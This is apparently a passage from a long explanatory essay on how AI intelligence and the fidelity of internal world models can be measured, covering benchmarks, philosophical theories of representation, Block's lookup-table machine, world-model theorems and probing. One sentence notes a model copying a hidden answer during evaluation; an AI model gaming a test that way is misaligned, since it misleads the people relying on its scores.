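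### Right answers without the intended idea

A correct answer to a sound question can mislead even when the solver hasn't cheated. A puzzle might show several bars in each example and require the solver to keep the tallest. If the tallest bar is always on the left, a solver who keeps the leftmost bar will get full marks without considering height.

In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave models puzzles similar to ARC-AGI-1 and asked for the rule behind each answer as well as the answer itself. With text input, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did. With image input, accuracy fell sharply, but the models still stated the intended rule in a substantial share of cases and often failed to apply it correctly. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract from text and understated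 their ability to abstract from images.

This method relies on the rules that models state, which may not be the rules they used to produce their answers. An unintended rule that fits every example is also not a logical mistake, just as 58 is a possible continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8. A better check is to add a puzzle for which the two rules give different answers, such as one with the tallest bar on the right.

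*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) examines the opposite failure, in which a model explains an idea correctly but can't use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways, which well-chosen "keystone" questions rule out. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still not understand it. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, and found it widespread in the models they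 tested.

One reply is that people also fail to apply concepts they can define. Another is that GPT-4o recognised its own bad rhyme, which suggests that it had the concept but lacked control over its writing. Mancoridis and colleagues interpret the same contradiction as a sign that its grasp of the concept was incoherent. The example fits both readings. Models that check a draft before answering may make fewer such mistakes, but even then, a test that works for people needs separate evidence that it works for machines, as the earlier comparison of GPT-5's mathematics and memory also showed.

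Many benchmarks lack good evidence that their scores measure anything beyond the benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found common weaknesses in how developers defined the quality they wanted to measure, chose the tasks and scored the answers. The review distinguishes face validity (whether a test looks suitable) from content validity (whether its tasks cover every important part of the quality). SWE-bench Verified has good face validity because its problems come from real software projects, but OpenAI's audit found that its scoring was not always accurate. Results from a weakly designed benchmark can still be accurate, but they don't give readers good grounds for the broader claims that people base on them.

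### Replacing intelligence with generality

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that we should stop trying to measure intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should do well at a wide range of tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent this range (stability), and that an inner quality called intelligence explains the results (realism). They would keep only generality. As evidence, they show that ARC-AGI scores do not follow the same pattern across models as ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This shows that the two measure different things, but it doesn't show which is the better guide to useful work, since people may vote for a pleasant style.

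Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's weighted average performance over a range of tasks. This is essentially the capability formula from the first section, so someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights. They see it as an advantage that testers can update the tasks as needs change. This avoids a fixed list, but scores based on different lists are hard to compare.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate the case against realism with engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that a shared "athletic intelligence", a list of numbers, determines how well a robot plays each sport. Dhar and colleagues claim that no finite list could do this because the sports make incompatible demands. But a list of three numbers, one for skill at each sport, would satisfy their definition. Realism would be supported by a list that predicts the results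 and is much shorter than the number of tasks, and the success of Epoch's single number is some evidence for that. Dhar and colleagues reply that overlapping demands among tasks can explain the correlations without any inner quality. We cannot yet tell from the data which view is right, for the same reason that we cannot tell which of Burnham's explanations is right.

Dhar and colleagues accept that an average score is not enough, since two systems can have the same average while one fails at easy tasks and the other only at hard ones. They therefore add a measure of generality from earlier research, 1/S, where S is the spread of a system's successes over levels of difficulty. Suppose one system solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves everything up to difficulty 10. By their formula, S is 0.29 for the first and 9.13 for the second, so the first scores about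 32 times higher on generality, although the second can do everything the first can and much more. The measure makes sense only for comparing systems of similar capability, and it needs a scale of difficulty like the ones Zhou and colleagues built.

They also claim that testing on n tasks with m questions each reduces the error in proportion to 1/√(nm). Their derivation does not support this, because it has two separate error terms. One shrinks with the number of questions and the other with the number of tasks, so adding questions cannot remove the second. If a system's true scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, a random sample of 25 tasks leaves an uncertainty of about 4 points in the system's average score, however many questions each task contains. Benchmark tasks are also not a random sample, because researchers favour subjects such as mathematics, where answers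 are easy to check.

Measuring generality instead of intelligence avoids a dispute about what underlies the scores, but it doesn't make them more reliable. Someone still has to decide how to score a model when a correct repair fails the test or the model copies a hidden answer.

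## What makes an internal representation faithful to the world?

The remaining account of intelligence is based on how well a system's internal states match the world, rather than on its scores. We can judge whether a state is accurate only if we know what it stands for, which philosophers call its content. A thermometer reading of 20 on a mild spring day is about right if it stands for 20 degrees Celsius, but badly wrong if it stands for 20 degrees Fahrenheit.

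The maker of a dial decides what its numbers mean, but nobody assigned meanings to the cells in a rat's brain, so their content must come from something else. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that a state's content must depend on what produces the state, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour results, but he notes that philosophers have not agreed on how. Their theories differ most on what counts as a mistake.

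### Information and the problem of error

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Smoke from a window is evidence of a fire in the house, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Information in this sense is correlation, which mutual information measures. But *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) warns that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment without having any state that represents it.

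If correlation alone determines what a representation stands for, there is no room for error. Suppose a nerve cell in a small animal fires when a large bird passes overhead, and 60% of these birds are eagles, 30% crows and 10% kites. If the firing stands for "eagle", it is wrong 40% of the time. If it stands for "eagle or crow", it is wrong 10% of the time, and if it stands for "eagle, crow or kite", it is never wrong. The correlations do not favour "eagle", and a theory that always chose the most probable description would make every representation true, so fidelity would be perfect by definition. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

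A brain state's strongest correlation does not settle what it represents. Shea points out that a brain state usually correlates most strongly with the other brain states that cause it, and that an animal may rely on a state that correlates only weakly with the presence of a predator, because missing one would be fatal.

### What a state is for

A rock conveys information about the temperature, just as a thermometer does. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) suggests that the two differ in function, since only the thermometer is supposed to show the temperature. On this theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it is in error when it occurs without that thing. If an animal's nerve cell fires at both eagles and crows, but natural selection preserved it because it helped the animal hide from eagles, the cell is in error when a crow triggers it.

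*Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about a system that responds to faces and also to objects that look like faces. Correlation alone doesn't justify calling its response to a face-like object a mistake. The justification comes from also assuming that faces matter more to the animal.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau focus on the function of whatever responds to the state. Other bees use a honeybee's dance as a guide to nectar, so the dance is wrong if it sends them where there is none. Shea uses the broader idea of a task function, which Egan summarises as an outcome that a system produces robustly and that either a designer intended or a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised. In a neural network, training can be the process that stabilises the outcome.

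### Sharing structure with the target

A map represents a set of things at once, through the relations among its parts. *Predication as Structural Representation* quotes a definition from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, in which every relation between things in the world must have a corresponding relation between their representations. A representation is then wrong to the degree that the two sets of relations don't match.

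*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) discusses the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. The tendency of two cells to fire together corresponds to the distance between two locations, so the pattern across many cells resembles the layout of the rat's surroundings. Rats can find food in a maze even without reliable landmarks outside it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the resemblance helps cause this success, because making the pattern more or less like the maze would make the rat better or worse at finding its way.

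Adding detail to a representation improves it only up to a point. A map with every detail of the territory would take too long to make and consult, and a statistical model that fits its data too closely predicts new cases badly. Leaving things out is therefore not always a failure of fidelity. Maps also differ from detectors, which only react to what is present. A system with a map can use it to plan a route before moving.

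### Can anything be a map of anything?

Five mugs in a cupboard can be paired with the five towns on the road in 120 ways. For any of these pairings, if we define the "separation" of two mugs as the distance between their towns, the separations match all ten distances exactly. The same construction works for any two collections of equal size, so if shared structure were enough for representation, every cupboard with five mugs would contain a perfect map of the road. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar objection against Bertrand Russell in 1928, and Shea calls a theory based on correspondence alone "implausibly liberal".

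The usual reply is that the system itself must use the relations. Someone invented the mugs' separations by looking up the answers, and those separations affect nothing in the cupboard. But the map system in the towns example subtracts its stored positions, and its answers depend on the differences. Shea's conditions, as Egan summarizes them, require that the correspondence concern features that matter to the task and that the system process the state by an algorithm crucial to performing that task.

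Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the variations that a system's operations respond to. If someone wrote the five positions in different colours of ink, the colours would not affect subtraction, so they would represent nothing for this system, even if they happened to match the towns' populations.

Another check is to change the road while keeping the map the same. If the third town moved from 3 to 4 km, four of the system's answers would become wrong, although nothing inside the system had changed. Updating the map would correct them. The match between map and road therefore explains the right answers, which supports Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's causal claim. Changing the road would not affect what happens in the cupboard.

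The reply answers the mug example, but it makes the theory depend on a clear idea of use. *Use and usability* considers a demanding version, on which information stored in a convenient format may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it. According to Artiga (2024), philosophers introduced structural representation to pick out processes that are hard to explain without representations. If the shared structure played no role in a process, describing the mechanism would be enough to explain it.

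### Accuracy, coverage, coherence and use

Fidelity has four parts, and a system can do well on some and badly on others. Accuracy is how closely the represented distances match the real ones. Coverage is how much of the target the system represents. A perfect map of only three of the five towns gives three of the ten distances. Coherence is whether the parts of the representation are consistent with one another. Changing one entry in the table of distances destroyed its coherence, although the other nine entries stayed accurate. Use is whether the system relies on the representation, since a program could store a perfect map and still answer every question from a faulty table.

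Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies criteria of this kind to language models. By her account, a pattern of internal activity represents a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, if three conditions hold:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
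- Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

In Harding's example, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires that the model's activity normally distinguishes nouns from verbs, that the classification depends on that activity, and that the activity represents "waltzes" as a verb in this case. Harding proposes testing such claims with probes and interventions. The explanation gains support if correcting only the activity for "waltzes" improves the classification. If the activity carried no information about nouns and verbs, the model would lack a representation of the difference rather than have a false one.

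*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a small network that compares faces. When part of the network treats two different expressions as the same, that error helps explain the network's wrong answer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. A system may reason badly from an accurate representation and fail, or it may succeed despite an inaccurate one. This is a fair objection to using the criterion to decide whether a state is a representation. But fidelity still requires the possibility of error, because the accuracy of a state that could not be wrong would be uninformative.

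*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal state of a model to be similar to a belief. Such a state would mark a sentence as true or false and help determine what the model writes. The requirements are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet them to a greater or lesser degree.

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that a representation is faithful, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test sentences. Earlier researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences without negations. On common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had detected something other than truth.

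Coherence requires, for instance, that a model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" also accept "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check this without knowing where the cup is, so coherence is useful when nobody knows the answers. But coherence alone does not make a representation faithful. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that an internal state that tracks what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

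Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way for cities, numbers and every other subject. They call this a pragmatic requirement, because researchers could hardly use a representation whose format changed from topic to topic, though the model might work just as well with one. Uniformity therefore makes fidelity easier to measure but, unlike coverage, is not part of fidelity itself.

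### Two faulty maps

Five towns lie along a road at 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 km. Map A doubles every position, giving 0, 2, 6, 12 and 20. Map B has the right positions but swaps the last two towns, so the fourth is at 10 km and the fifth at 6. Both maps cover all five towns and are coherent, since each describes a possible road. A system could use either in the same way. They differ only in accuracy, and which one is more accurate depends on the measure used.

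| Measure | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the ten distances | 5 km | 2.4 km |
| Correlation with the true distances | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pairs of towns in the right order | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Towns with the right nearest neighbour | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Map B is better for estimating walking distances because its errors are less than half as large on average, but map A is better for choosing the shorter of two trips because it always ranks them correctly.

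Even a definite purpose may not determine which map is better. Suppose a car can travel 7 km before it runs out of fuel. A driver using either map would judge six of the ten possible trips correctly. With map A, all four mistakes would be ruling out trips that the car could make. With map B, two mistakes would be of this kind, but the other two would leave the driver stranded, because the map shows the fifth town as 6 km from the first and 5 km from the second, when the real distances are 10 km and 9 km. Both maps lead to the same number of mistakes, but most drivers would prefer map A.

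Map A's errors also depend on how the system reads it. A program that halved every result would give all ten distances correctly. This illustrates Harding's principle that a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. A program that swapped the last two labels would also repair map B, and a complicated enough correction could get the right distances from any five different numbers. But then the correction would contain the knowledge of the road, and the numbers would contribute no more of it than the mugs do. Fidelity is therefore a property of the stored numbers together with the procedure the system actually uses to read them.

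### Does this relativity defeat fidelity as a definition?

Whether one map is more faithful than another depends on which relations someone chooses to count and for what purpose. A critic could say this makes fidelity no more objective than a benchmark score or universal intelligence, which also depend on someone's choices.

However, the system itself limits the choice. Its processing uses some relations and not others, and researchers can be wrong about which. How the system was selected, trained or designed also helps determine what the representation is for. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Omitting the colour of the sky does not make a model of the atmosphere inaccurate if it was built for weather forecasting. So although fidelity is relative, it is specific and not arbitrary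 for a system with a clear job.

The limits are weaker for a language model. Harding points out that pre-training and later tuning have different objectives, and that researchers often want to explain a model's success on tasks it wasn't trained for. Her criteria apply to one task at a time, and *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general. The objection is reasonable, but researchers can answer it by testing whether a model relies on the same representation in many tasks.

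Defining fidelity in terms of purpose also brings success back into an account that was supposed to look beyond it. If a representation's function is to help a system do something, we can't specify which relations matter without mentioning what the system does. Fidelity and capability remain distinct, because a rat with an excellent map of a maze still can't find food if the maze contains none. But anyone who makes a claim about fidelity has to specify what the system represents faithfully, in which respects and for which tasks.

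### Fidelity of outputs

Some definitions apply the idea of fidelity to what a system produces. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate further examples of it. His measure is

Δ = sup<sub>f∈F</sub> |σ({f(x) : x ∈ S}) − σ({f(x′) : x′ ∈ Ŝ})|

S is the set of given examples, and Ŝ is the set the system generates. F is a group of judges, human or automated, and each judge f gives every item a score from 0 to 1. σ combines a judge's scores for a set into one number, for instance by averaging, and "sup" takes the largest difference any judge finds. The system counts as intelligent with respect to the concept if Δ is no greater than a chosen tolerance, ε.

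Ng's example of a concept is the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Suppose one judge gives real frames an average score of 0.90 and generated frames 0.84. The difference, Δ, is 0.06, so the system passes with a tolerance of 0.1. If a more observant judge gives them 0.90 and 0.60, Δ rises to 0.30 and the same system fails. So this definition is also relative, but to the judges rather than to the relations the system uses. Turing's test is the special case in which the outputs are conversation and the judges are people. Ng acknowledges that judges cannot verify performance more precisely than their own margin of error allows.

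Ng's definition ignores how a system produces its outputs. He accepts that a system that relies heavily on memorised examples can qualify as intelligent. He treats the ability to learn as a separate dimension and places Chollet's measure there. Under his definition, the table and the map of the five towns would be equally intelligent with respect to the ten distances.

Under the formula, a system that simply returns the examples it was given also gets a perfect result. The two sets are identical, so every judge gives them the same scores and Δ is exactly zero. Ng could require the outputs to be new, but his judges score each item separately, so they have no way to check whether an output differs from the examples.

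## Does intelligent action require an accurate model of the world?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against definitions like Ng's that consider only outputs. He described a machine that could hold any conversation for an hour without working anything out.

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined programmers who write one sensible reply to every sentence a judge could open with, then one to everything the judge could say next, and so on until the replies cover the full hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores the conversations as a tree. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds it in the tree, prints the stored reply and moves to that branch.

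Block credits this machine with "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius until people learn his method. They then think less of his intelligence but not of his moves, so their concept of intelligence must depend partly on how behaviour is produced. Block allows that Martians with very different mental processes from ours could be intelligent, and he rules out only processes like the machine's.

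Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* defends the opposite view and discusses a version of the machine that controls a whole body. A computer looks up the state of the body's sense organs in a spreadsheet, sends the muscles the signal stored beside it, and opens the next sheet. Pelczar identifies beliefs and other cognitive properties with the way a system's outputs depend on its inputs, so on his view the spreadsheets have the same beliefs as the person whose behaviour they reproduce. His view is consistent, but it does not distinguish working out a reply from finding one that somebody else worked out.

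### Why nobody could build the machine

Block made the admittedly arbitrary assumptions that English has 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. The tree is smaller because it holds only one reply to each of the judge's sentences, but 50 sentences from the judge still produce about 10<sup>750</sup> branches, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

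Block replies that a definition of intelligence fails if an unintelligent system could meet it in principle, even if the laws of physics rule that system out. He also suggests ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but accepts that they only postpone the explosion in size.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that the task of intelligence is to prevent this kind of explosion. Their view suggests amending the definition so that a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. Block points out that accepting this amendment means conceding his argument, because the amendment sets a condition on what happens inside the system.

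He is right about definitions, but good conversation is better evidence about real machines than his example suggests. A language model the size of Chinchilla, about 10<sup>12</sup> bits, cannot hold a list of 10<sup>750</sup> replies, so it must generate nearly all its replies from something far more compact. Several researchers have tried to prove that a system that acts well must contain a model of its environment.

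### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a heating and cooling system that keeps a room at 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by how low it kept the entropy of the outcome, which is the average number of bits needed to report it. The entropy is zero if the room is always at 20 degrees, and one bit if it is at 18 degrees half the time and 22 degrees the other half.

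Conant and Ashby proved that, under certain assumptions, the simplest regulator that minimises entropy always responds to the same state in the same way. For example, it might heat a room on cold days, do nothing on mild ones and cool it on hot ones. They called this pairing of states with responses a model.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the regulator's response could be the same for every state. In a cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, the best regulator does nothing all year, so its "model" does not distinguish snow from a heatwave. The entropy measure also ignores whether the outcome is good, so a heater that keeps a room at 50 degrees scores as well as one that keeps it at 20. The theorem therefore shows that a good regulator can be consistent, which is a much weaker result than its title suggests.

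### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state, and they define a world model as a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

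The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without any randomness. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem states that anyone who knows how such an agent would act can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

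|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P̂ is the estimate. The proof is a procedure for finding P̂ by offering the agent choices.

For example, a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. A researcher who wants to find this number from the robot's behaviour gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left at the start and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right at the start and have the door open more than k times. The robot has to return to the door for every push and can't change how likely the door is to open, so only its first turn affects its chance of achieving the goal.

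| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

As k increases, a perfect robot switches from right to left at 7, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7. The exact match is partly luck, since a robot facing a door that opens 72% of the time would switch at the same point. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, counting one step for the first turn and two for each push. At this depth, the formula allows an error of up to 0.145. The researcher needs only the robot's first turn for each value of k and never has to watch the door. Repeating the procedure for every transition yields a complete world model.

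A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore choose either option when k is 6 or 7, so the estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Longer goals compensate for this unreliability. With 1,000 pushes, the formula limits the error to about 0.02.

Rare events are an exception. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the same robot and 1,000 attempts give a limit of 0.0014, which is larger than the probability. The robot could treat the outcome as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions, which is worrying if the outcome is a disaster.

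Richens and colleagues also prove that agents whose goals concern only the next step need no model of the world. A robot that must open the door on its next move has to know that pushing works better than knocking, but not whether pushing works 70% of the time or 20%.

They tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

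| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing the goal depth beyond 50 hardly helped, presumably because the agents' own knowledge of the environment had become the limit. The procedure worked well even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, not that agents built without one develop one.

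### Randomness and hidden states

The proof uses goals that few people would have, such as having a door open at most six times in ten. Choosing well between such goals amounts to predicting how often the door will open. An agent could be good at everyday tasks without being good at these predictions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler bets are enough to estimate the probability that the door opens. A perfect robot bets on the door opening three times in a row (34%) over staying shut once (30%), but it bets on the door staying shut once over opening four times in a row (24%). These two choices alone place the probability between 0.682 and 0.724. As the goals get longer, the error also shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

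Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that tossed a coin to choose left or right would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. For a failure rate of 0.2 and 1,000 pushes, the guaranteed error is 0.022 if the agent may choose at random and 0.016 if it never does. Random choices therefore hide some of what an agent knows, but a sufficiently capable agent must still know the odds.

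His most surprising extension is to agents that cannot see the whole state, even those to which every state looks the same. After the first turn, such an agent can wander at random, because it will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. The goals concern what happens to the door, so the agent can achieve one without ever knowing it. Cifuentes calls this a "weirdness" and notes that it disappears if the goals concern only what the agent observes. But then an agent can be perfect without knowing the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from its behaviour. He adds that the result might also fail if slower success counted for less.

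Realistic agents have deadlines and see only part of their surroundings. The extended theorem gives weaker support for the necessity of world models in these agents than the paper's title suggests.

### A model in the choices or a model in the system?

Richens and colleagues say that learning such a policy (the rule that gives an agent's action for every goal and situation) is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They add that their theorem does not show how the agent uses the model or whether the agent plans with it.

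Block's machine shows how large this gap is. One robot might store the number 0.7 and use it to calculate its first turn. Another might store a list that says "right" for every k up to 6 and "left" from 7 onwards. The procedure recovers 0.7 from both, although the list doesn't contain that number. If the door changed, the first robot would need one new number and the second would need several new entries, as with the map and the table of distances between the five towns.

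The size of Block's tree doesn't rule out the second robot. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so a perfect agent for all of them could hardly be a list. But the proof uses only a few goals for each transition. The random environment above has at most 500 possible transitions, so with ten goals for each, a list of 5,000 entries would cover every first choice. The theorem therefore establishes that a capable agent has the information in a world model, but having the information is only one of Harding's conditions for representation. Given the limits of memory, it is reasonable to guess that the agent also stores the information compactly.

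The procedure has an advantage over methods that read a network's activity. Because it is the same for every agent and nobody fits it to the answers, the knowledge it recovers must come from the agent. It can also reveal mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, true or false, the procedure returns that model. A robot whose model wrongly had the door opening 40% of the time would switch at 4, revealing the error to the researcher. This version assumes from the start that the agent has a model, and if an agent has a good model but plans badly, the procedure may not find it.

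### Acting well without an accurate model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. His robots used simple layers of control to connect sensors to motors, without a central map. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Because such a robot senses its surroundings again instead of relying on memory, it cannot act on an outdated map.

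Observing the world instead of modeling it works when observation is easy and mistakes are reversible. But a robot must predict the result of an irreversible move, because it cannot observe that result beforehand. Brooks's successes therefore fit the theorem about agents whose goals concern only the next step, while his claim that all intelligence could work this way conflicts with the main theorem. Richens and colleagues add that some systems trained without an explicit model seem to have developed one anyway.

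Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, accepts that animals have representations but doubts that these are accurate. His interface theory of perception compares what we see to the icons on a computer screen, which help us use the machine by hiding what goes on inside it. In his evolutionary simulations, creatures that perceived only the usefulness of things drove out creatures that perceived things accurately.

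Four ponds, numbered from shallowest to deepest, illustrate his argument. Only ponds 2 and 3 are safe to drink from. A creature that can see only two colours does best if ponds 2 and 3 look green and ponds 1 and 4 look red. It always drinks safely, but it cannot tell the shallowest pond from the deepest. A creature that sees the two shallow ponds as green and the two deep ones as red represents depth more truthfully, but half its drinks are unsafe.

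Berke and colleagues replied in 2022 that animals have many goals, and that perception mostly stays the same when goals change. A person may think of a stick as firewood at one moment and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same. In their simulations, the more independent goals a creature had, the closer useful perception came to accurate perception. In the pond example, suppose the creature also needs to hide, and only ponds 3 and 4 are deep enough. Each pond then suits a different combination of needs, so a fixed set of colours that serves both goals has to distinguish all four.

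This reply is convincing about which differences a creature must perceive, but less so about structure, because four arbitrary colours would distinguish the ponds without showing which are deeper. A creature would need the order of their depths only if it had a goal that depended on it, such as finding a pond deeper than the last one.

Engineers have built planning systems that omit detail on purpose. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2020, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being told the rules. It plans with a learned model that is trained only to predict the reward, the value of the position (how well the game is likely to go from there) and which moves are promising. The model doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen, so it can leave out a decorative background that never affects the score.

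Researchers call a model value-equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same values for the purposes at hand. For example, a slippery path might lead to a north meadow 70% of the time and a south meadow 30% of the time. If both meadows are worth 5 points, a model that gives each a 50% chance still values the path correctly, at 5 points. If the north meadow becomes worth 10 points and the south one nothing, the path is worth 7 points, but the model still values it at 5. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 that as the set of values and strategies a model must handle grows, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left.

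This result agrees with those of Berke and Richens. A model that is wrong about most things can be enough for a system to act perfectly toward one fixed goal, but not if the system has to be ready for almost any goal. MuZero is therefore evidence that skilled planning doesn't require an accurate model, but it isn't evidence that general intelligence can do without one.

### What LeCun thinks language models lack

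Yann LeCun criticizes language models on the grounds that AI needs a world model. At a summit in Paris in early 2025, he said that AI could not yet match a house cat, which can plan very complex actions (Brodsky, *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*). He wants systems that learn how objects behave from sensory input such as video, remember things consistently and plan their actions step by step.

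LeCun bases part of his argument on quantities of data. A large language model trains on text that would take a person half a million years to read. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight in 16,000 waking hours. "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text," he concluded. The case of blind children weakens this comparison. LeCun says that touch takes the place of sight for them, but touch supplies far less data and they still become intelligent. The amount of data may therefore matter less than what it is about and whether the child can act on it.

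LeCun was still making similar objections after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports part of his position, since it implies that a system that reliably achieves varied, long-term goals must have the information a world model contains. They also see this as a reason to build explicit models, as LeCun proposes. But the theorem applies to any design, so a sufficiently competent language model would have that information too. The theorem does not establish whether a system can learn this information from text alone, or from text combined with images and practice at acting.

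Other computer scientists Brodsky interviewed agree that world models matter but doubt that saying so is much of an advance. Pedro Domingos thinks AI systems could develop their own world models, though nobody yet knows how. Stuart Russell notes that AI has used world models since the 1950s, and that the hard part is planning with them. Nobody could plan a holiday by working out 800 million muscle movements in advance, even with a perfect model of every muscle. He says people plan by using many models at different levels of detail, from large actions down to moving a finger to type a letter.

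## Can fidelity be measured inside a neural network?

Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers what an agent's choices imply about its environment, but it cannot distinguish a stored model from a stored list of choices. To find out which a network has, researchers have to examine its internal activity. They may find that this activity contains information about the world, that the network uses the information, or that the information is arranged in the same way as the things it represents. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

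### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. She runs many sentences through the model and saves the list of numbers that one layer produces at each word. She labels each list "noun" or "verb", sets some aside and trains a probe on the rest. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "noun" if the total is positive. Training adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs match the labels as well as possible. She then tests the probe on the lists she set aside.

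If each list had only two numbers and the weights were 2 and −1, the activity (3, 1) would give 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, so the probe would output "noun". The activity (1, 4) would give −2, so it would output "verb". A probe that uses a weighted sum like this is linear. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can detect patterns no weighted sum can express.

The language model's own weights stay the same throughout. Only the probe learns, and it may learn too much.

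### When the probe learns the answer itself

A powerful probe could learn to identify each word from the network's activity and memorise its part of speech, for example that "table" is a noun. Its success would then show only that the activity identifies the word, which the input text also does.

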